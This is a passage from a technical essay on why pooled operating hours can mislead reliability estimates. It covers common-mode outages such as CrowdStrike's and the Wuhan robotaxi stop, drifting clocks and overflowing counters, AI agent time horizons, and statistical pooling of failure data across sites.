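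The shutdown was deliberate, because a unit that detects an error in itself should normally stop and let the backup take over. This works well if the error comes from a broken component, such as a cracked circuit board. The Board criticised the Ariane programme for guarding only against random hardware failures of this kind. The backup gave no protection when the error came from a number that was too large.

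### Triggers that follow a good record

On 15 January 1990, a New York switch in AT&T's long-distance telephone network developed a minor fault and reset itself. When it came back into service, it sent messages to neighbouring switches in quick succession. Because of one misplaced instruction in their software, two messages arriving within about a hundredth of a second of each other could corrupt a switch's data, so the neighbours reset themselves too. When they recovered, they sent out the same pattern of messages. All 114 switches ran this software, and for about nine hours roughly half of all calls failed.

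AT&T had installed the software in mid-December, so the network had run well on it for about a month, or some 80,000 switch-hours. The trigger came from the copies themselves. If any switch can start the chain of failures, a network with ten times as many switches has ten times as many places for it to start. A clean record from a small network would then overstate the reliability of a larger one, even when measured in calendar time.

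The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 was far larger. The company's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent content files that describe new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a sensor release from February 2024 defined a type of content with 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not read a value for that field. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the first files of this type sent to customers.

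On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that specified an actual value for the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. The program that checks new files had passed this one because it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

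A rough calculation shows how little unit-hours would have helped to predict that one file would crash all 8.5 million of those computers. If they had all run the February release continuously for four months, they would have accumulated about 25 billion unit-hours without this crash. The apparent upper bound on the crash rate would have been 1.2 in 10 billion per hour, or one crash somewhere among the 8.5 million about every six weeks.

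A defender of the sum could argue that the July file changed the product, so the earlier hours belonged to a predecessor. CrowdStrike classes such files as configuration data, not code, but the argument has merit because the file changed what the software did. By the same reasoning, though, a product that receives new files every few days would have to restart its record every few days, however many copies there were. If the record does not restart, anyone relying on it has to assume that it also applies to files that haven't been written yet.

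### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service got stuck in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026). Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) puts Apollo Go's fleet in the city at over 1,000 cars, so about a tenth of it stopped. The disruption lasted around two hours. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* mentions at least three related accidents, and police reported no injuries.

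The cause is still unclear. Police initially reported a system failure. In Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger said an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Five months later, when rides resumed in some outlying districts, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Apollo Go had disclosed neither the trigger nor the repairs. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from 27 November, describes road tests ahead of a phased return to commercial service but also gives no cause.

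iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives the most specific account. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and then followed a "minimal risk" rule that required them to stop where they were. iFeng names no official source, and the account does not explain why most of the fleet was unaffected. If it is right, the cars' driving software may have worked as designed. Stopping is sensible for one car that has lost its connection, but a hundred cars stopping at once on ring roads create a hazard, much as the Ariane units' orderly shutdown did.

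According to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), Baidu reported in November that Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres while "maintaining an excellent safety record", and its chief executive, Robin Li, said robotaxis were roughly ten times safer than human drivers. Distance driven is a reasonable basis for a claim about ordinary collisions, which mostly happen to one car at a time, but not for a claim about how often a city's robotaxis stop together.

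Calendar time is a better basis for estimating how often shared failures occur. Fully driverless commercial service in Wuhan began in August 2022, about 3.6 years before the stop. One shared failure in that period gives an upper bound of about 1.3 a year at 95% confidence. FintecDaily also mentions that several cars stalled in the streets in July 2024 and that a map fault interrupted service the following month. If those count as shared failures too, there were three in 3.6 years, and the bound rises to about two a year. Both bounds assume that the fleet and its software stayed constant, which they did not.

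### One failure or a thousand

An outage that stops 1,000 units can count as one failure or as 1,000. Either count gives a correct rate with the right denominator. Suppose 1,000 units run for a year, or 8.76 million unit-hours, and one outage stops them all. Dividing 1,000 unit failures by the unit-hours gives one failure per unit per year. Dividing one event by 8,760 calendar hours gives one event per year. The two rates agree because the outage stopped every unit.

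Dividing one event by the unit-hours wrongly gives about 0.11 failures per million hours, which makes each unit look 1,000 times as reliable as it was. This mistake is easy to make because an incident log normally has one entry per incident, while the operating hours come from a meter on every unit.

Counting one event that stops 1,000 units as 1,000 failures gives the right average but overstates how precisely the rate is known. A thousand independent failures would fix the rate to within about 6%, but with one event in a year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one event in 40 years to 5.6 a year. A record should therefore list each event and the number of units it stopped, so that readers can judge how much evidence there is and how severe the events were.

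Even that may understate the harm, which often grows faster than the number of units. A recovery team that can deal with five stranded cars an hour needs 20 hours for 100 of them. Waymo's robotaxis stopped when the traffic lights went out during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Many cars were trying to reach the company's systems at once while the mobile network was also down, according to Tech Brew. After the Wuhan stop, China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses after Baidu Apollo Go*, so the stop harmed other companies too.

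### Staggered updates

The simplest protection against a bad update is to release it in stages. CrowdStrike began doing this with its content files after July 2024. Each file goes first to a small group of computers, and the company waits and looks at the data they send back before releasing the file to a larger group. Customers can also decide when and where to accept the files.

Staggering updates reduces the number of copies that each faulty update stops, but not the number of faulty updates. If an update meant for a million copies goes first to a group of 1,000, a fault that appears immediately stops only those 1,000. This moves the fleet from the bottom row of the table above to the second row, and raises the bound on a copy's mean time between failures from four months to 333 years.

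Releasing software in stages works only if the fault appears before the next stage begins. Staging CrowdStrike's February sensor would not have revealed its fault, which stayed dormant until the July file arrived. AT&T's fault took a month to appear, and some faults appear only after a copy has run for a long time. Waiting longer between stages catches more of these faults, but security software has to respond quickly to new attacks, and computers are exposed while they wait for protection. Dates, power cuts and failures of a shared server can affect every copy at once, however the release was staged.

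While an update is spreading, the fleet's operating hours are split between two releases, so there is less evidence about each. An operator who permanently keeps half the copies on an older release gains some protection against new faults, but has to judge each release on a smaller record.

### Different designs for the same job

A more ambitious remedy is to have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and decide the output by majority vote. Butler and Finelli consider a system with three versions, which fails if at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3p², or three in a trillion. With one input per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours, a rate too low to show by testing the system directly.

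The calculated failure probability depends on the versions failing independently. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Physical faults in separate boxes have separate causes, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and two teams may misread the same ambiguous sentence or overlook the same awkward case. Butler and Finelli report that experiments with separately written versions also cast doubt on independence.

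Testing cannot establish that versions fail together rarely enough. The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so no pair can be more likely to fail together than the system is to fail. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion runs, a tester would first have to show the same for every pair, which takes as much testing as the method was supposed to avoid.

This is an argument against precise figures, but different designs may still be worth having. A second inertial unit with different software might well have saved Ariane 5. The CrowdStrike failure shows the value of variety on a larger scale, since more than 99% of Windows machines did not crash, although many of those that did belonged to organisations that run critical services. A voting system gives no protection, however, if all its versions depend on one server or one power supply.

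### Trying out the trigger in advance

The direct remedy for the loss of a shared service is to make each copy able to manage without it. A Chinese national standard, whose final draft dates from June 2026, requires an automated driving system to control the car safely on its own when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to iFeng. A car that can pull over is less of an obstacle than one that stops in its lane, though 100 cars looking for somewhere to pull over on the same road might still block it.

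An engineer can test for a shared trigger on a single copy, for example by setting its clock forward to 29 February, cutting a car's network connection on a test track, or sending a telephone switch two messages a hundredth of a second apart. Other copies with the same software and settings will very probably respond in the same way, so an afternoon's test can reveal more about the trigger than a year of failure-free service from a million copies.

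Testing covers only the triggers that someone thinks to try. Before the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike had 12 test cases for the type of content involved, which its engineers had chosen as representative of normal use. The company now tests every field in its content files with a non-wildcard value, which would have exposed the fault.

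## Many short runs compared with one long run

Adding up operating hours gives a copy's first hour after start-up the same weight as its thousandth. This is justified only if the copy's chance of failing in the next hour does not depend on how long it has been running. It often does, because parts wear, memory fills up and small errors accumulate.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate h(t) is the failure rate of a copy that has already run for t hours without failing. For a mechanical part, t normally counts from when the part was new, because switching it off does not reverse wear. For software, t normally counts from the last restart, which clears most of what the program has built up in memory. In the Poisson model, h(t) is a constant, λ.

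The chance of getting through a run of s hours depends on the area under the curve of h(t) between 0 and s, written H(s):

chance of no failure in s hours = e^(−H(s)), where H(s) = ∫₀ˢ h(t) dt

For n independent runs of length s, the chance that none fails is e^(−nH(s)), where H(s) is the cumulative hazard over one run. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on H(s) of 3.0/n. So if 1,000 week-long runs all finish without failure, the chance of failure in another week-long run is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This holds whether the hazard rises, falls or stays level during the week.

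The formula does not include the hazard h(t) at times after s. If the hazard were constant, the same 1,000 runs would imply that the chance of failure in a year-long run is below about 14%. Without that assumption, they place no upper limit on that chance, and neither would a million week-long runs.

A supplier can split the total hours by time since restart to show how much of the total comes from long runs. Suppose a fleet has 500,000 failure-free unit-hours, of which 490,000 come from the first week after a restart and 10,000 from later weeks. The upper bound on the failure rate is about six per million hours for the first week but 300 per million for later weeks. These bounds still assume that the rate is roughly constant within each period, and the data can't include runs longer than the release has existed.

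### A counter that overflows after 248 days

The Boeing 787 has four main control units for the generators on its engines. In 2015, Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a problem found in laboratory testing. A software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode (Federal Register, 2015). If all four units had been switched on together, they would all shut down together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA does not give the counter's size, but one that counted hundredths of a second up to 2³¹ would overflow after 248.6 days.

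If 1,000 of these aircraft were each powered day and night for ten years, except for a brief restart once a week, they would collect about 88 million unit-hours without encountering the fault. The apparent upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.4 per 100 million hours, which gives an aircraft left on for 248 days about a one-in-5,000 chance of losing power. But that aircraft would be certain to lose power if its units had started together. The fleet would miss the fault because it cannot occur until about hour 5,950, and no run would last beyond hour 168. One set of units left running on a laboratory bench would reveal the fault in 248 days, with about a 15,000th of the fleet's hours, and adding aircraft would not shorten that wait.

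The FAA first limited the length of runs by requiring operators to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which took an hour's work and cost about $85 each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software in the control units, after which operators could stop the repeated shutdowns.

Regular restarts can also protect against faults that nobody has found yet. If a product's longest recorded run is a week, restarting it every week keeps future runs within the lengths already on record. However, each restart interrupts operation, and some products cannot be interrupted.

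### A clock that drifted

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the software handled time.

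The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count into a real number, but it could keep only 24 bits, so it lost some precision. The resulting error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the system ran. The error shifted the patch of sky that the radar searched for the target by 7 metres after one hour, 55 metres after eight and 137 metres after 20, by which point the radar was searching in the wrong place. After 100 hours the shift was 687 metres.

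The army had designed the Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours at one location. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so however many four-hour runs the system made, the error would have reached only a fifth of the level at which the radar lost its target.

Short runs could have revealed this fault, unlike the one in the Boeing counter, because the error grew steadily from the first hour. A record of whether the system tracked each target would have shown nothing wrong until about hour 20, but measurements of the shift would have shown the problem much sooner. Israeli forces had measured the shift and reported, two weeks before the attack, that the search area had moved by 20% after eight hours. Patriot officials knew that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. At the rate the Israelis measured, that would take 20 hours.

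According to GAO, the army did not use the Israeli data to make this calculation. Officials assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They sent a warning about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Short runs can therefore predict long ones if engineers measure the quantity that is changing and know how it will keep changing. This would not have helped with the 787, whose control units still work normally on day 247.

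Testers can also avoid a long wait by starting the software in the state it would have reached after a long run. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the probability of failure changed during a mission, the tester would have to put the system into a random state typical of each point in the mission and then feed it random inputs. A tester needs only minutes to set a counter to the value it would reach after 247 days, but has to know that the counter matters.

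### What parallel copies do well

Many products never need to run for long. The flight system in Butler and Finelli's example only has to work for ten hours at a time. If it restarts before each flight, its behaviour after 248 days of continuous running doesn't matter, and ten-hour runs on many copies are the right kind of evidence.

To find how long a test would take, Butler and Finelli divide the mean time to failure by the number of copies, which assumes a constant hazard as well as independent failures. To see how much depends on the constant hazard, compare it with the Weibull distribution, a standard model for a changing hazard, in which the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−(t/τ)^k). The constant τ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with running time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. For n copies started together, the chance that all survive is

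e^(−n(t/τ)^k) = e^(−(n^(1/k) × t/τ)^k)

The expected wait for the first failure is therefore shorter by a factor of n^(1/k), not n. The last column below shows this for a hazard that rises in proportion to running time (k = 2), with the same mean time to failure for a single copy and no restarts.

| Copies on test | Wait with a constant hazard (Butler and Finelli) | Wait with a hazard proportional to running time |
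|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 361,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11,400 years |

If the hazard rises in proportion to running time, running 10,000 copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure only 100-fold, because each copy is tested only at ages when failure is still unlikely.

Even a fleet's whole working life may be too short to show that a system meets the most demanding targets. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million hours of operation.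 If the fleet retired without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 30 times the requirement.

Large fleets are much better at finding faults whose triggers are rare but can occur at any point in a run. The classic evidence is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the study had an unusual strength because IBM charged customers by machine usage, so Adams knew how much the software had run as well as how often it failed. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

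A laboratory that ran the software on one machine for a year would have about a one-in-5,000 chance of meeting a given fault of this kind. Ten thousand customers running it continuously would together meet that fault about twice a year. A program may contain many such faults, and if it had 1,000, a single customer would meet one every five years on average.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from a small number of frequent faults, which users find early. For most faults found late in a program's life, a typical user does better to wait until the fault causes trouble before installing the fix, since every fix can introduce new errors.

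### The half-life hypothesis for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting it. Developers can run thousands of short tasks cheaply, so it would be useful if the results predicted success on long ones.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR collected the most widely used data on this question. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and measured how each agent's success rate varied with the time people took to do the tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

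In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing (a constant hazard) in each minute that a task would take a human. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. With a half-life of one hour, an agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life, or about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

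A chain of subtasks would produce this pattern if any one failure ruined the whole task and the agent could not recover. It would then make no difference whether someone described an hour's work as one task, six ten-minute tasks or 60 one-minute tasks.

Under this hypothesis, success on short tasks predicts success on long ones, but a high success rate on short tasks can mean a low one on long tasks. An agent that succeeds on 99% of one-minute tasks would complete 55% of one-hour tasks and 0.8% of eight-hour tasks. Even 1,000 one-minute tasks without a failure would only establish, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3% a minute, which is compatible with a success rate of just 24% on an eight-hour task.

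The first data roughly fitted the constant-hazard hypothesis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes the hypothesis predicts. Across models, METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the predicted factor is about three. Human results departed from the hypothesis more clearly, because people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

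Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data and finding that the shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, an agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% success would complete 9% of 64-hour tasks, compared with 0.4% under a constant hazard. But it would do worse on short tasks, with a 99% horizon of about 25 seconds instead of seven minutes.

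The data are too sparse to settle figures such as the 99% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 99 times in 100. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits only slightly better than the Weibull but puts this horizon about 20 times as high.

### Repeated runs of the same task

A falling curve of this kind does not show that the hazard falls within any single task. Suppose the agent's hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would then succeed on 4% of ten-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25%, and nearly all of those successes are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

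Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted across tasks gives only a lower limit on k within a task. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. Adding more tasks would make the fitted curve more precise but would not show which of the three is happening.

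Running each task more than once can help show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. By the same algebra as for copies started together, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant, that factor is two. In the example of hard and easy tasks, the agent succeeds in both of two runs on 56% of one-hour tasks and in a single run on 56% of two-hour tasks. A factor below two suggests a rising hazard, and a factor above two suggests a falling one.

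Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data. No model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely in the falling-hazard range. In the earlier release, the intervals for all five leading models lay entirely in the rising-hazard range. Zhao calculated these intervals using only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together may share a fault in their computing equipment, and the resulting failures can look like a rising hazard.

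The later release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten leading models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks for which people's times had been measured rather than estimated, none of the ten models showed a rising hazard. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and there is no way to confirm this from the data.

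A rising hazard here has two possible interpretations. Agents may make more mistakes as they go on, perhaps because earlier errors lead to later ones. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, in which case the agent's hazard need not change while it works.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, across 22 models and 108 tasks, with three runs of each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most of the successful runs had used. An agent's next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list after a call that was off the list than after one that was on it. Successful and failed runs were similar on this measure for the first half of the work and differed clearly only towards the end.

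This is hard to reconcile with independent steps and fits the idea that errors build up. But the tasks took only about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, and a run can stray from the usual tools and still succeed. Lee also estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points.

Separating the two explanations requires running the same task at several lengths, and METR's data contain each task at only one length. An experimenter could give agents the first quarter, the first half and the whole of one project, run each version repeatedly, and plant errors along the way to see whether the agents recover.

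## Differences between sites

Adding up hours across installations also assumes that an hour at one site carries the same risk as an hour at any other. A controller in a dairy and the same model in a cement works may run identical code, but they receive different inputs, and their owners maintain them differently. If failure rates differ between sites, the pooled rate is an average, and a new customer needs to know whether it applies to their own plant, which contributed no data to it.

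### What varies from site to site

Installations of one product commonly differ in these ways:

- Settings. An option that one customer switches on may run code that no other site uses.
- Attached equipment. Sensors and networks from different makers deliver data at different speeds and with different errors.
- Workload. Some sites make more demands than others, and the mix of demands differs too.
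- Surroundings and maintenance. Heat, dust and unstable power wear out hardware, and some owners restart the product more often than others.
- Record-keeping. A careful technician logs faults that someone elsewhere would clear with a restart, so the site with the most recorded failures may only be the one with the best records.

Sites may also run different releases, and copies of an AI model may run on different hardware.

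### What a pooled rate describes

If site i has a failure rate λᵢ and runs for tᵢ hours, its expected number of failures is λᵢtᵢ. Dividing all failures by all hours therefore estimates

(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …) / (t₁ + t₂ + …)

The pooled failure rate is the average of the sites' rates, weighted by exposure. Suppose site A fails once per 100,000 hours and site B fails nine times. If they run for equal hours, the pooled rate is five per 100,000 hours, which describes neither site. If site A then grows until it supplies nine-tenths of the hours, the pooled rate falls to 1.8, although neither site has become more reliable.

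The bound from a clean record also applies to this average. If sites fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is e^(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …)), which depends only on the total. So 500 installations with 1,000 clean hours each support an average rate below six per million hours at 95% confidence, even if the sites differ. But the same record is compatible with 499 sites that never fail and one that fails on average three times per 1,000 hours, which is 500 times the bound, so the low average would not protect that site's owner.

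A further problem for a customer with a new site is that the 500 sites are only a sample. Suppose one site in 1,000 has a combination of settings that makes the product fail every ten hours, and the other sites never fail. The average rate over all possible sites is then 100 failures per million hours, about 17 times the bound. Yet a random sample of 500 sites has a 61% chance of including no such site and so having a clean record. At 95% confidence, a clean record shows only that fewer than 0.6% of sites are this bad. Running the same 500 sites for ten times as long would not lower that figure.

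### Carrying a record to a different workload

Engineers can correct for a known difference in workload. Ehrenberger, in *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile*, treats a program as a set of paths, each the sequence of instructions that one run follows from start to finish. Moving the program to a new site changes how often each path runs, but the chance that a given path fails stays the same if the data on that path are similar at both sites.

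The worked example is a piece of code with four paths that ran 30,000 times without failing. The pooled bound on the probability of failure per run is one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. For a single path, the bound is 3.0 divided by the number of times that path ran.

| Path | Runs on record | Bound for the path, per 10,000 runs | Share of runs at old site | Share at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
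| 1 | 12,000 | 2.5 | 40% | 1% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 3.3 | 30% | 9% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 10 | 10% | 80% |

The new site uses path 4, which has the shortest record, for 80% of its workload. Ehrenberger calculates that the bound rises from 1 to 6.9 failures in 10,000 runs. This is slightly too low, because the formula counts each path's share of the runs twice. Path 4 could fail ten times in 10,000 of its own runs, so it alone could contribute eight failures in every 10,000 runs at the new site.

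A simpler rule, which gives the right figure, is to multiply the old site's bound by the largest factor by which any path's share of the workload has grown. Let πᵢ be path i's share of the old workload, wᵢ its share of the new one and pᵢ its probability of failure. The program's overall probability of failure is the sum of πᵢpᵢ at the old site and the sum of wᵢpᵢ at the new one. The second sum cannot exceed the first multiplied by the largest ratio wᵢ/πᵢ. Path 4's share has grown from 10% to 80%, so the bound becomes eight in 10,000.

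That factor is never below 1, because shares that add up to 100% can't all shrink. Applying a record to a different workload can therefore weaken the bound but never tighten it. A path that never ran at the old site has an infinite ratio, so the record gives no useful bound for the new site.

The method requires a count of how often each path ran, and a real program may have millions of paths. Ehrenberger proposes adding a small arithmetic operation to each block of code, so that the final result identifies the path. The counts are kept in a search tree, where finding one path among a million takes only about 20 steps. The usual conditions for deriving a bound from failure-free runs also apply, and actions that the software is due to take on a specific future date need a separate check. Ehrenberger admits that the method may cost as much as verifying the software normally, and expects it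 to be worthwhile only for safety applications.

### Testing whether sites are alike

Often nobody knows how the sites differ, and engineers have only the failure count from each one. Suppose four sites each run for 100,000 hours and record 0, 1, 0 and 7 failures. The pooled rate is eight failures in 400,000 hours, or 2 per 100,000. The fourth site's rate is 3.5 times the pooled rate, and the other three sites' rates are below the pooled rate.

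Chance alone produces some variation, so the usual first step is a chi-squared test. If all four sites had the same rate, each would expect two failures. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

[(0 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² + (0 − 2)² + (7 − 2)²] / 2 = 34/2 = 17

The statistic has three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sites, because the total of eight fixes the last count once the others are known. If all the sites had equal rates, a statistic of 17 or more would occur about one time in 1,400.

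That probability relies on an approximation that works badly when the expected counts are as small as two. An exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. If the sites are alike, each of the eight failures is equally likely to occur at any of the four, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 equally likely arrangements. Only 100 of them are at least as uneven as the one observed: four with all eight failures at one site, and 96 with seven at one site and one at another. The exact probability is 100/65,536, or about one in 655. This is more than twice the approximate probability, but still strong evidence that the sites differ.

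The test also assumes that failures at one site are independent. If the fourth site's seven failures were a single burst from one faulty sensor, the counts become 0, 1, 0 and 1, and there is no sign of a difference.

With few failures, even large differences between sites go undetected. If the four sites had recorded only two failures between them, both would be at the same site by chance a quarter of the time, and no result could be more uneven than that. With three failures, all three would be at the same site by chance 6% of the time. An exact test at the usual 5% level therefore can't detect a difference between four equally exposed sites until there have been at least four failures.

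When no site has had a failure, there is only one way to distribute the failures among the sites, so no test can show that the sites differ or that they are alike. A supplier's statement that "the data showed no significant variation between sites" is therefore not evidence that they are alike if the record contains no failures. The case for treating the sites as alike has to come from knowledge of their settings, equipment and workload.

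When there are many sites, some will have bad records by chance. Among 500 identical sites that average two failures each, about two will have seven or more. An engineer who looks only at the worst site and takes its record at face value will often blame the site for what was bad luck.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between treating all sites as identical and treating each as unique. It estimates each site's failure rate from its own record and, with less weight, from the records of the others. The longer a site's record, the closer its estimate is to its own rate rather than to the average.

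The standard version is the gamma-Poisson model. Failures at site i follow a Poisson process with rate λᵢ, and the rates themselves vary between sites according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. A gamma distribution has two parameters, α and β, with mean α/β and variance α/β². It is convenient because updating it takes only addition. After nᵢ failures in tᵢ hours, the distribution for site i is another gamma, with parameters α + nᵢ and β + tᵢ. The new estimate of the site's rate is

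(α + nᵢ)/(β + tᵢ)

The estimated failure rate for each site is the rate it would have if it had started with α failures in β hours and then added its own failures and hours. This estimate is a weighted average in which the site's own rate gets a weight of tᵢ/(β + tᵢ), where tᵢ is the site's operating hours, and the average over sites gets the rest.

To apply this to the four sites, an analyst estimates α and β from the spread of the counts. The counts have a mean of 2 and a sample variance of 34/3, or about 11.3. Poisson variation would account for 2 of that variance, so the remaining 9.3 comes from real differences between sites. A gamma distribution with that mean and the remaining variance has α = 2²/9.33 = 0.43 and β = 21,400 hours. The estimate for each site then gives 82% of the weight to the site's own rate and 18% to the average.

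| Site | Failures | Rate from own record | 95% upper limit | Rate after partial pooling | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 13.1 | 6.1 | 10.2 |

All rates in the table are per 100,000 hours. Complete pooling would give every site a rate of 2 and an upper limit of 3.6, which is about half the rate observed at the fourth site. Partial pooling changes the fourth site's estimated rate only slightly. It halves the upper limit for the two clean sites because most similar sites also did well.

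The model also predicts how many failures a fifth site might have in its first 100,000 hours. Complete pooling gives a 14% chance of no failures and a 0.5% chance of seven or more. The gamma-Poisson model has the same average but makes both outcomes more likely, at 48% and 9%.

These figures are less precise than they look, because four sites give little information about how sites in general vary. The calculation treats 0.43 and 21,400 as exact, but fitting the same model by maximum likelihood, another standard method, gives 0.37 and 18,500. The fourth site's estimate changes only from 6.1 to 6.2. The larger uncertainty is whether a fifth site would resemble the first four at all.

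Partial pooling assumes that the sites are exchangeable. This means that, before seeing the failure counts, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular site to do better or worse than another, so swapping the sites' names would not change the analyst's expectations. The analyst may still be sure that the sites differ.

Exchangeability fails if engineers know of a relevant difference between sites. Suppose they discover that only the fourth site uses a particular flow sensor. They should then separate the groups, which gives one failure in 300,000 hours without the sensor and seven in 100,000 hours with it. A new customer who has the sensor should look at the second figure. However, someone looking for an explanation afterwards can nearly always find something unusual about the worst site, so the engineers should check whether the sensor is the cause, for example by fitting it to a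 controller elsewhere.

Exchangeability also fails if the supplier has chosen which sites to count. Customers who had trouble in the first month may have removed the product, leaving hours from sites where it suited the conditions.

### How the nuclear and oil industries pool failure data

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of thousands of pumps, valves and generators, few of which have failed often at any one plant. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out methods for estimating these rates. Analysts plot each plant's rate with its confidence interval and test whether the plants differ. If they do, one option is empirical Bayes, which fits a gamma distribution to the plants' rates, as in the example above. Because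 this ignores the uncertainty in α and β, the handbook includes a correction that widens the resulting intervals. The other option, hierarchical Bayes, gives α and β a prior distribution, so the results include that uncertainty.

Oil and gas companies have shared failure data since the early 1980s in a project called OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data). Its multi-sample estimator starts with the pooled rate, θ. It then compares the spread of the sites' rates with the spread that chance would produce and takes the excess as the variance between sites, σ². Finally, it calculates a new average in which site i has a weight proportional to

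1/(θ/tᵢ + σ²)

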